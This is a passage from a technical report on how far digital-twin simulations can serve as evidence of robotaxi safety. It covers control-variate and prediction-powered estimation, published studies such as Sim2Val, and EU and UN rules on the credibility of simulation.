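Fleets record only the conditions they drive in. All the Chandler crashes for which police noted the road surface happened on dry roads, so the reconstructions provide no evidence about braking in the rain. Chandler also has a larger share of fatal crashes between crossing or turning vehicles than the rest of the Phoenix area, and the Phoenix area has a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than the rest of the country. A twin that passes every check in Chandler could therefore still be wrong about other conditions, such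 as an icy motorway.

Old crashes also can't show how people will behave around robotaxis. Scanlon and colleagues point out that human drivers may misread what an ADS is about to do, or drive differently when they see one. Either could cause crashes unlike any in ten years of police reports.

Outsiders have even less information than developers. US rules require companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the public versions can lack the details needed to reconstruct the crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report in which a speeding SUV crossed three lanes in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo car that had begun to slow down. The exact day and the street names are redacted, so an independent engineer can't look up the junction's layout or build a twin of it.

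Developers also choose which simulations to publish. If an ADS and an attentive human were equally good, the ADS would still do better in about half of all reconstructed crashes, and a company that published only those results would appear to beat the human every time. The Santa Monica estimate may honestly describe a typical case, but a single published case can't show that. Waymo could show whether the case is typical by running the same human model on every crash it has to report and publishing all the results, including the inputs.

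## Estimating road risk from many simulated and few real tests

A developer may have a hundred drives that it has both recorded and simulated, and thousands more that it could simulate from the fleet's logs. It can combine them statistically, using the paired drives to measure the simulator's error and the additional simulations to reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few real tests.

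### Correcting a real average

Suppose a team wants to know how close its cars come to other vehicles, on average, when they cross a junction. It records 100 real crossings, and the closest distance averages 10.0 metres. When it simulates the same crossings in its digital twin, the average is 12.0 metres. It then simulates 900 other crossings from the fleet's logs, and the average for these simulations is 11.0 metres.

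The twin overstates the distance by 2 metres on the recorded crossings. That error doesn't explain the difference between 12.0 and 11.0, because the same twin produced both averages. The difference suggests that the 100 recorded crossings happened to be roomier than most, in which case the real average of 10.0 metres is too high as well. The team therefore lowers it:

estimate = F̄ − β (Ḡ_pairs − Ḡ_extra) = 10.0 − 0.9 × (12.0 − 11.0) = 9.1 metres

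Here F̄ is the real average, Ḡ_pairs is the simulated average on the same crossings, and Ḡ_extra is the simulated average on the other crossings. The multiplier β sets how much of the difference between the two simulated averages to apply. Statisticians call a helper measurement like G a control variate.

The 2-metre error does not affect the estimate, because the twin adds it to both simulated averages and it cancels. More generally, if the paired and extra crossings come from the same distribution of situations, Ḡ_pairs and Ḡ_extra have the same expected value, however wrong the twin is. The bracket then has an expected value of zero, so the expected value of the estimate is the true real average.

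The gain is a smaller margin of error. With *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations, the variance of the estimate is

Var = (1/n) [ Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G) ] + (1/k) β² Var(G)

This is a quadratic in β, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best multiplier:

β* = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

In the example, *k*/(*k* + *n*) is 0.9. If real distances rise by a metre on average whenever simulated ones do, the last factor is 1 and β* is 0.9. Putting β* back into the variance gives

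Var = (Var(F)/n) × [ 1 − k/(k + n) × ρ² ]

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results for the same situation. If ρ is 0, the simulations add nothing. If ρ is 1, the bracket equals *n*/(*n* + *k*), so each simulated crossing is worth as much as a real one. Because the formula squares ρ, a mediocre twin helps little. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

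### What Sim2Val measured

*Sim2Val*, a paper by researchers from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, tested this on real drives. It paired 138 recorded episodes at intersections with runs of the same driving software in NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator, and added a further 781 simulated episodes. It then estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle and the car's average deviation from the centre of its lane.

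The variance of the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle fell by 82.9%, and the estimate changed from 10.6 ± 2.0 m to 9.6 ± 0.8 m. Matching that precision with real drives alone would take 138 / 0.171 ≈ 807 episodes. With a perfect simulator, the 781 extra simulations could have given at most the precision of 919 real episodes. For lane deviation at intersections, the variance fell by 81.7%. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the reductions for the two measures were 69.5% and 74.3%.

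These percentages come from the same data as the estimates. The team didn't check the new averages against a larger set of real drives, so the study shows how much the calculated margin narrowed, but not whether the estimate became more accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the simulator and the paired drives are internal to the company.

Neither measure counts crashes, and an average distance barely reflects them. Suppose one release never hits anything and keeps 9.6 metres away on average, while another drives identically except that it hits a vehicle in one episode out of 1,000. The second release's average is only about 1 centimetre lower, far inside the 80-centimetre margin.

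The team also tried a measure more closely tied to danger, the share of episodes in which time to collision falls below one second. This experiment ran entirely in simulation, with open-loop tests in place of the twin and closed-loop tests in place of the road. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43. With 565 pairs and 1,320 extra tests, the formula gives a variance reduction of about 13%.

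When the raw correlation is poor, engineers can train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the situation. The team did this for a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of 0.07. The network raised the correlation to 0.62, but the team had to use 40 or 50 of its 200 pairs for training and couldn't include them in the average. The final variance was about 6% lower than with real tests alone.

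### Prediction-powered inference and robot arms

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a close relative of this method in 2023 for scientists who have a few expensive measurements and many cheap machine-learning predictions. They called it prediction-powered inference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give its simplest form:

estimate = (average prediction on the unmeasured cases) + (average of measurement minus prediction on the measured cases)

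The second term, the rectifier, corrects the predictions for their average error. With the junction's numbers, the estimate is 11.0 + (10.0 − 12.0) = 9.0 metres. This is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied this method to robot arms, with simulated trials as the predictions, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). A real arm tried to pick up toy kitchen items and put them in the right place, and the researchers scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (success). They built a 3D model of each item from a photograph and ran the same task in simulation. For each estimate they used 60 paired trials and 700 to 2,100 simulated ones.

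The first robot controller had learned a single task, and its correlation was about 0.7. Its confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, a reduction that would otherwise have taken over 25% more real trials. The second controller, a general-purpose model, had a correlation of 0.59 when the researchers included a difficult starting position. Without that position, both the correlation and the benefit disappeared.

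| Test | Correlation | Effect of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim2Val*: nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | Variance down 82.9% |
| *Sim2Val*: time to collision under 1 second (simulation only) | 0.43 | Variance down about 13%, by the formula |
| *Sim2Val*: four-legged robot, no trained network | 0.07 | Variance down 0.3% |
| Badithela and colleagues: single-task arm | 0.7 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
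| Badithela and colleagues: general-purpose arm | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| Badithela and colleagues: general-purpose arm, easy positions | −0.05 | No gain |

The last row is the most relevant to self-driving cars. The arm almost always succeeded there, with an average real score of 0.98, so the real results hardly varied. The simulator didn't predict the few failures. The rectifier's variance was twice that of the real scores, so adding the simulations would have made the estimate worse. The same problem arises when a twin simulates a robotaxi that crosses junctions safely thousands of times in a row.

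Choosing β from the data, as the control-variate method does, avoids that harm in theory because β shrinks towards zero when the simulator is useless. But a team with few pairs can't measure the correlation well, and a badly chosen β adds noise. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and unlimited simulations, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the simulations to help, where n is the number of pairs. That threshold is 0.09 with 138 pairs, which is easy to meet, but 0.33 with 11 pairs. The four-legged robot's correlation of 0.07 was almost exactly at the threshold for its 200 pairs.

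Mani and colleagues also show that using the same pairs to choose β and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found a related problem when they tested the *Sim2Val* procedure on two simulators, with one standing in for reality so that the true answer was nearly known. Their results suggest that the intervals can contain that answer less often as the number of simulations grows. Their own intervals are valid for any number of trials, but they are wider. The estimate of 807 equivalent episodes is therefore probably somewhat optimistic, though a correlation above 0.9 leaves a lot of room for error.

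### Starting again with each release

A paired test needs the same release in simulation and on the road, so every update leaves the developer with few pairs. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for pairs by training a network on whatever results exist, including those from older releases and other countries, to predict how the current release will perform in a given situation. These predictions replace the simulator's results in the formula.

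One experiment used six successive versions of a driving model, with 1,000 results for each of the five older versions and 200 for the newest. Including the older results cut the variance of the newest version's estimated average score by 38.4%. Another experiment used results from the United States to help estimate a planning error in Germany, which cut the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%.

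This offers a partial answer to Koopman's demand that companies restart their mileage count after major updates. Old miles can help predict how the new release will perform, but only the new release's own results determine the average, so a wrong prediction makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. The evidence is still indirect, because the six-version experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of road tests. Luo and colleagues also leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

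### Comparing failure rates

The methods so far use the twin to make an average from real tests more precise. A developer might instead want to show that the twin is accurate enough to use on its own. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this and illustrates it with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%). The developer has decided in advance to accept the twin if, with 95% confidence, the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points.

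The observed gap is 1.15 points. Its standard error follows from the two sample sizes:

√( 0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 points

A normal curve centred on 1.15 with that spread has 83% of its area between −2 and 2. This is below the required 95%, so the twin fails.

A twin that fails this test may still be accurate. The observed gap is within the tolerance, but there are too few near misses for the developer to be confident that the true gap is also within it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, doubling the simulations to 4,000 raises the figure only to 0.91, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. After the developer improves the twin, a new run gives 58 near misses in 2,000 simulations, and the twin barely passes.

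The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios in the accepted twin and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the twin, but the real rate could differ by the 2 points the developer agreed to tolerate, so it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone give a tighter range, 3.4% ± 1.6 points, so the simulated scenarios add nothing when used this way.

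The 2-point tolerance also applies equally to errors in both directions, although a twin that underestimates danger is worse than one that overestimates it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a better, Bayesian version to future work. It would start from stated beliefs about the two rates and update them with the data, so a developer could calculate, for example, the probability that the real rate is no worse than the simulated one.

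If an assessor starts with no opinion about the gap, the same normal curve gives rough probabilities for its true size. With the original numbers, there is an 83% probability that the true gap is under 2 points, but only about a 9% probability that the road is no worse than the twin. The second probability rises to about 29% after the improvement that lets the twin pass. A safety case that quoted the twin's rate as an upper limit on the road's rate would therefore probably be wrong.

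Assessors have prior beliefs, such as trust in a tyre model that engineers have checked against measurements. Bayesian methods can use these beliefs, but the result then depends on how well the assessor expresses them. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this dependence. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that a target is met, and the calculation assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement.

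Risk estimates also depend on how failures are recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can either allow a planned movement or stop it. If the logs count the monitor's failures but don't distinguish needless stops from missed dangers, even a conservative calculation can give a dangerously optimistic result. Telling the two apart can require simulation, because when the monitor stops the car and nothing happens, the log can't show whether the stop was necessary.

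### When no pair contains a crash

The near-miss example has 17 events on the road, but a set of 138 paired episodes will usually contain no crashes. If a team scores each episode 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, a set with no real crashes has only real scores of 0, so the measured covariance with the twin and β are both 0. The control-variate method then estimates a crash rate of zero with a margin of error of zero, no matter how many simulated cars crash.

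Fixing β at 1 doesn't solve the problem. If the twin also shows no crash in the 138 pairs but shows 4 in the 781 extra episodes, the estimate is 4/781, or 0.5%. That is the twin's own crash rate, because pairs with no crashes on either side give no correction. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies a related method, reports that the method's intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events with few measurements.

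With no crash in 138 real episodes, the mileage formula from the start of the report gives a 95% upper bound on the crash rate of 3.0/138, or about 2% per episode. If an episode covers 8 seconds at 12 metres per second, this bound is equivalent to one crash about every 4.5 kilometres.

Even a fleet that has crashes to pair gains less than it might expect. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, derived a simple rule for rare yes-or-no events. They were predicting power cuts, but the mathematics also applies to crashes. With unlimited simulation, the share of the variance that the predictions remove is approximately

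recall × precision

Recall is the share of real crashes that the twin also shows as crashes, and precision is the share of the twin's crashes that also happen in reality. In the earlier example of 1,000 recorded situations, the real truck and the twin each braked hard in 20 situations, but both did so in only two. Recall and precision for hard braking are therefore both 10%, so the simulations remove about 1% of the variance, even though the totals match.

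Precision is the harder of the two to achieve. Suppose one episode in a million has a crash, and the twin reproduces every crash but also shows a false one in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. Only about 1% of the crashes it shows are real, so the gain is again about 1%. Iyanda and Arief prove that the benefit disappears as events get rarer unless the false-alarm rate falls at the same pace.

They also note that estimating an event's rate to within 10% takes about 400 observed events, however rare the event is. At Waymo's published rate of crashes with a serious injury or death, observing 400 would take 40 billion miles. An excellent twin, with 80% recall and 80% precision, would reduce this to about 14 billion miles. Measuring a twin's recall also requires a good number of real crashes for comparison.

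Earlier work estimated risk only in simulation. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes how to estimate a vehicle's crash rate in simulated overtaking with fewer runs. This saves computing time but doesn't estimate the crash rate on real roads.

### Ordinary driving and emergencies

A correlation of 0.995 applies only to the episodes in which the researchers measured it, and Waabi's realism score has the same limit. A twin with the wrong tyre grip can match the road closely in gentle driving and still simulate an emergency stop incorrectly.

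The method can correct for this when emergencies among the pairs reveal the error, but the pairs rarely include any. If one episode in 10,000 needs full braking, a random set of 138 has about a 1.4% chance of including at least one.

Simulated traffic can also hide emergencies if its drivers are too cautious. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a leading car braking in front of a follower that obeyed the intelligent driver model. A pilot with the model's default settings produced no contact because the follower kept such a large gap. The researchers had to include more aggressive drivers to get a realistic range of outcomes. If a twin's traffic can't crash, its crash score doesn't vary, so the score can't correlate with real crashes.

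One response is to report how the error varies between situations instead of its average. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) gives a method for estimating, for example, the error that a simulator stays under in 90% or 99% of situations. Its example uses language models that imitate survey respondents, but the method does not depend on the type of simulator. The number of pairs still limits it, because 138 random pairs have a 25% chance of including none of the worst 1% of situations.

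### What a stale twin does to the estimate

All these methods assume that the paired and the extra situations come from the same distribution, and that the fleet will meet this distribution on the road. An outdated twin (see the section on keeping twins current) can break this assumption.

Suppose the city has narrowed the lanes at its junctions, but the twin still has the old ones. If the team uses the old lanes to simulate both the pairs and the extra episodes, the mistake affects both simulated averages and cancels like any other simulator error. The correlation between simulated and real results may fall, which widens the margin of error, but the estimate stays unbiased.

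The estimate becomes biased when only one of the two sets is out of date. Suppose the pairs come from drives recorded after the change, and the 781 extra episodes come from logs recorded before it, when cars kept 1 metre farther apart. The difference between their simulated results then reflects the roadworks as well as chance. With β at 0.85, the estimate is 0.85 metres too high, which is about as large as the margin of error in the intersection test. Adding more old logs narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove the bias.

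Engineers can correct for a difference between the extra set and the pairs by reweighting, but only if they have recorded it. If night crossings make up half as large a share of the extra set as of the pairs, engineers can double the weight of each night crossing and reduce the weight of the day crossings to match. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) treats such corrections formally and points out that the developer must first decide which mix of situations the estimate should describe.

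Selecting drives deliberately causes the same problem as staleness. *Sim2Val* acknowledges that teams tend to collect the interesting or dangerous drives. If the 138 pairs are mostly near misses and the extra episodes are ordinary traffic, the bracketed term in the formula no longer averages zero.

### Testing the dangerous situations separately

Selection can be an advantage if the developer accounts for it. Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a sum over types of situation:

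θ = Σ_i θ_i p_i

where p_i is how often type *i* occurs and θ_i is how often the car fails when it does. Suppose a fleet's logs show that a cyclist runs a red light close in front of a car in one crossing out of 10,000. The team stages 138 such encounters on a wet track with a dummy, and the car avoids all of them. The upper bound on θ_i is still about 2%, but multiplied by p_i it becomes about two crashes per million crossings. Random road drives would need about 1.4 million crossings without such a crash to show the same.

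The twin is also more useful here because the distance at which the car stops short of the dummy varies from run to run. The team can pair each measured distance with the simulated one and use control variates to estimate the average margin across many speeds and timings. These pairs include full braking, which ordinary drives lack.

Testing time grows with the number of situation types. A hundred types with 138 runs each would take about 550 half-days at the pace of the Berkeley team's track tests, and a major software update could require repeating many of the runs. The sum also covers only the types that somebody has listed, and the fleet's logs provide p_i only for those that have happened often enough to count.

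## What regulators require, and how much of it published studies supply

A developer who has measured a twin's error still has to persuade an approval authority to accept the twin's results as evidence. The European Union has had detailed rules for this since 2022. In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two more sets of rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, but as of December neither directly binds any manufacturer.

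### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. It would then enter into force at once, except in countries that had objected or chosen to apply it later.

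Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), such a regulation formally exists once WP.29 has voted for it. Each party must then start its own process to bring it into national law, and a party that decides it can't do so must tell WP.29 why. According to *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, China's delegate told a UN working group in January that a Chinese regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

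### What Regulation 185 asks of a manufacturer

Regulation 185 covers systems that drive without human supervision, including those that may ask a driver to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal commentary on both UN texts, explains that the manufacturer must show in a safety case that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The texts prescribe no fixed test procedures. Japan's delegate told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark.

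UN News (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties. They need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the ADS. Their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. After deployment, they must continuously monitor and report on performance so that authorities can assess how the vehicles do on real roads.

The credibility requirement also applies to physical tests. *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, Connected Automated Driving's summary of the January draft, mentions simulation toolchains, track testing and road testing together. This makes sense because the Berkeley team found that track results can also vary from run to run.

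Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would explain in the guidance that these tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. The tests may also go beyond the operational design domain, the conditions in which the ADS is designed to drive. For example, an assessor might want to know how a fair-weather robotaxi responds to a sudden downpour. The assessor could not rely on a twin that the manufacturer has checked only on dry roads to find out.

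Manufacturers have considerable leeway in applying the standard of a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records a British proposal under which they would explain how they apply the standard, and could use either a modelled reference driver or a set of expected behaviours. How they apply it can decide the result, because the two UN driver models that Olleja and colleagues tested brake at very different times.

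Many details will depend on a guidance document that is still a draft. It covers simulation credibility and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds no new obligations. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports. If Regulation 185 enters into force in January, the first applicants will have to prepare their files before the guidance is final.

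### What it means to qualify a test environment

In October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for qualifying test environments. It has three levels: how well the test environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how engineers use it. For the junction twin, the first level would concern whether the simulated car stops where the real one does, and the second how the team builds and checks its simulator. The third would concern misuse, such as testing braking in the rain on a twin with dry-road physics.

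Lambertenghi and colleagues illustrate the limits of qualification with the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings. The protocol combines qualification of the simulation model with physical checks, and the simulated car perceives its surroundings perfectly. A qualified model can therefore support a rating within that procedure, but it doesn't show that the car's cameras would detect a cyclist in low sun. Qualification also can't replace the choice of scenarios, because a well-qualified twin of the junction provides no evidence about roundabouts.

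### The EU's rules for simulation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers may use simulation, track tests and road drives as evidence, but simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

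The physical tests include a cyclist crossing the lane at 15 km/h (4.2 metres per second), which is slower than the electric bike in the earlier example. The authority may vary the test parameters and request additional scenarios, so it could test a faster cyclist, but the minimum list doesn't require one.

One part of the regulation sets out how a manufacturer must show that its simulation is credible. It covers five things:

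- how the manufacturer manages its models and their releases
- the expertise of the people who validate and use them
- a description of the toolchain, its assumptions and its limits
- the origin and quality of the data
- checks of the code, comparisons with reality and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty

The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority assesses the handbook and may carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain.

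How much scrutiny a model needs depends on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the simulated results influence the ADS. Some models need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about the rest. A twin that supplies evidence about braking for cyclists would almost certainly need a full assessment, but a crude one that engineers use only to look for bugs might not.

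The regulation gives no numbers for accuracy. The manufacturer chooses the measures, sets the limits and must justify why they are acceptable for the purpose of the test. This is sensible, because a tolerance of 1 metre could be too strict for a highway merge and too loose for a parking garage. But two manufacturers could set very different limits for the same kind of test, and the regulation does not require them to publish them.

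The EU also uses a different safety standard from the UN's. It defines an unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard reflects ordinary human driving, so it may be easier to meet than the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. Such systems may not exceed 30 km/h, and the authority sets the pass criteria for a list of test scenarios. The European Commission presented the new requirements as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year for valet-parking vehicles. The amendment left the credibility requirements for simulation unchanged.

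The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems sets out similar principles for driver assistance. Its annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains has almost the same title as the EU's text for automated vehicles. Drivers who use these systems must watch the road at all times and remain responsible, so an attentive driver may still brake if testing on a digital twin missed a failure. A missed failure is more dangerous in a robotaxi because nobody is in the driver's seat.

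### A credibility file for the junction

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the junction twin as evidence that its new release brakes in time for cyclists. The table shows what the manufacturer's file might contain and which entries the EU text calls for. The figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for the junction twin | Does the EU text require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of use | Braking for a crossing cyclist on a dry road in daylight, at 8 to 14 metres per second | Yes |
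| Known limits | No wet roads; no camera views more than 2 metres from the recorded path | Yes |
| Input data | Source and quality of the logs, map and brake measurements; how the team calibrated the tyre model | Yes |
| Age of the data | Date of each log and map; date on which a fleet car last confirmed the layout | Not named; inferred from the duty to record data quality |
| Validation runs | 30 paired stops, comparing detection, speed and stopping point | Yes, but the number of runs is an inference |
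| Error limit | Average error in stopping distance under 1 metre | Yes, but the manufacturer chooses the figure |
| Safety margin | 1.8 metres added to every simulated stopping distance | Yes, but the level of confidence is an inference |
| Wrong verdicts | Separate counts of false alarms and missed failures | Not named; inference |
| Version control | A stored copy of every simulator version behind the evidence, with each result traced to its version and settings | Yes |
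| Expiry | New paired runs after a change to the software, the sensors or the street | Not named; inference |

The 1.8-metre margin comes from the paired runs. The team drives the real car towards a dummy cyclist at five speeds, six times each, and simulates the same 30 stops in the twin. On average, the real car needs 0.4 metres more to stop than the twin predicts, which is within the 1-metre limit. The standard deviation is 0.8 metres.

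If the errors follow a normal curve, and allowing for the small sample, there is a 5% chance that the next real stop will be more than 1.8 metres longer than predicted, and a 0.1% chance that it will be more than 3.2 metres longer. A simulated car that stops 3 metres short of the cyclist therefore passes with the first margin and fails with the second. The Commission requires "proper safety margins" that reflect the uncertainty, but it doesn't specify the confidence level. Thirty runs are also too few to confirm that the normal curve still holds for errors as rare as one in 1,000.

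The count of wrong verdicts needs to be interpreted as carefully. If the twin and the track agree on all 30 verdicts, and all 30 are passes, the formula from the start of the report still gives an upper limit of about 10% (3.0 divided by 30) on the missed-failure rate. An authority could not learn this from the average error alone.

The regulation also requires a sensitivity analysis to identify the parameters that most affect the results. At 12 metres per second, reducing the simulated car's braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared lengthens the stop by 1.3 metres. An extra tenth of a second before the car brakes adds 1.2 metres. The file should therefore cover tyre grip and timing in the most detail, and features such as the colour of the buildings in less, unless the analysis shows that such features delay detection.

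Two provisions are harder to satisfy. Random elements such as simulated traffic must be repeatable on demand, so the team must store the random seed along with the fitted scene, the map and the traffic model. The manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the toolchain performs the same way in scenarios it has not validated. Paired stops on a dry road cannot ensure this for a wet road, however many the manufacturer runs. It can only argue that the same physics applies, or narrow the scope.

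### What 235 studies measured

Published research could help manufacturers and authorities decide what makes a good file. The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how much of this evidence exists.

The team searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for English-language work since 2018 on testing automated driving and the relation between simulation and reality. From the 4,195 publications it found, the team removed 1,009 from outlets whose peer review it could not verify, 2,899 that were off topic and 52 surveys, which left 235 studies.

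Three reviewers independently classified ten pilot studies and agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then divided most of the remaining screening among themselves, which left many decisions to a single reviewer. The review also omits company reports published outside peer-reviewed outlets, such as Waabi's account of its realism score. Manufacturers' private files may contain better evidence than the literature.

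Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the reality gap, and 222 (94%) report some procedure for measuring the gap or validating a method. Only 132 (56%) make a direct or matched comparison between simulation and real data. In 40 studies the reference contains no scene, sensing or vehicle control, which leaves almost nothing to compare the simulation with.

The reviewers sorted the measures into families, and the four in the table concern how closely a simulation matches reality. The EU text's examples of validation measures fit these four fairly well.

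| Family of measures | Examples in the EU text | Studies that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | Detection rate | 107 (46%) |
| Behaviour of the driving software | Positions, speeds, start of braking | 96 (41%) |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration | 37 (16%) |
| Safety outcomes | Time to collision | 34 (14%) |

Only 61 studies use more than one of the four families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. A manufacturer that wanted to trace how a dull rendering of a cyclist leads to late detection, late braking and a collision would find few published examples to follow. Even those 61 studies may not help much, because a study can report detection accuracy and stopping distance without testing whether one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies test that link.

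The review also classifies each part of a test by how it works during the run. A street reconstructed from logs counts as "pseudo-real" because it is based on real observations, although the real street is absent. The category helps to separate two uses of real data that are easy to confuse. Researchers can use real data to build a simulator or as a reference for checking its results, but only the second use provides evidence that those results are accurate.

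At the junction, a program fits the cyclist's jacket to the camera images in a log. If the rendered jacket matches those same images, the fitting worked, but the match doesn't show that a new release would brake in time, because that release would approach at another speed and see the cyclist from other positions. To test the twin's prediction about braking, the team needs a real drive that wasn't used to build the twin. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train or calibrate a simulator.

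The EU text doesn't require manufacturers to keep calibration data separate from validation data. They must document their validation data and describe how they calibrated their models, so an assessor could notice an overlap. Adding one sentence to the UN guidance could close this gap.

Outside checks are also difficult because 188 of the 235 studies (80%) report no public code, data or other test material. The reviewers call for shared sets of paired real and simulated runs that include all four combinations of pass and fail across the two and separate routine situations from those close to the limit. An authority could use such a set to judge whether a manufacturer's error rate is normal.

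### When the twin or the street changes after approval

The EU rules require the manufacturer to describe what changed in each release of its simulator, record the internal review that accepted the release, and maintain the handbook for as long as it uses the simulation. The manufacturer may reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, but the rules don't specify which changes make those results invalid. For example, replacing the program that renders the camera images could change when the driving software detects a cyclist, but the manufacturer decides whether to repeat the 30 paired stops.

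The rules don't address what happens to a digital twin when the street it models changes. If the city moves a cycle crossing by 3 metres, the simulator's version number and every document in the file stay the same. The closest provision, in force since March 2026, requires the operating manual for an automated valet parking system to include a process for assessing planned changes to the place where the system operates. The provision protects the parked cars and the people walking among them, but it doesn't mention simulation and wouldn't cover a city street.

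Monitoring in service could reveal an outdated twin indirectly. EU manufacturers must report without delay any collision that causes serious damage or an injury needing medical assistance. Each year they must show that they have found no inconsistencies between the vehicles' performance on the road and the performance assessed before they went on sale. If that assessment relied partly on a twin, this is close to comparing the twin's forecasts with results on the road, a comparison no developer appears to have published. However, the rules don't define an inconsistency, so thirteen collisions where the twin predicted eight might count as one or might be attributed to chance. The reports also go to authorities, not to the public.

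The UN texts also require monitoring, but it is less clear what manufacturers must do with the findings. Under guidance proposed by the European Commission and its research centre, manufacturers would analyse every reported occurrence but would not always have to make a correction. A developer could therefore analyse a near miss, find that its twin has the wrong lane layout and record the error without repeating any tests. It is unknown whether the final guidance will rule this out.

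The UN group lists "system updates and thresholds" as future work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Its successor is due to meet for the first time in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with the safety case and in-service monitoring on the agenda (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help such a group set a threshold. Researchers would make controlled changes to the ADS, the simulator or the sensors. After each change, they would repeat all the paired tests and, separately, only those the change seems likely to affect. Comparing the results would show how much track time the shorter procedure saves and how many wrong verdicts it misses. The experiment could also include a moved crossing.
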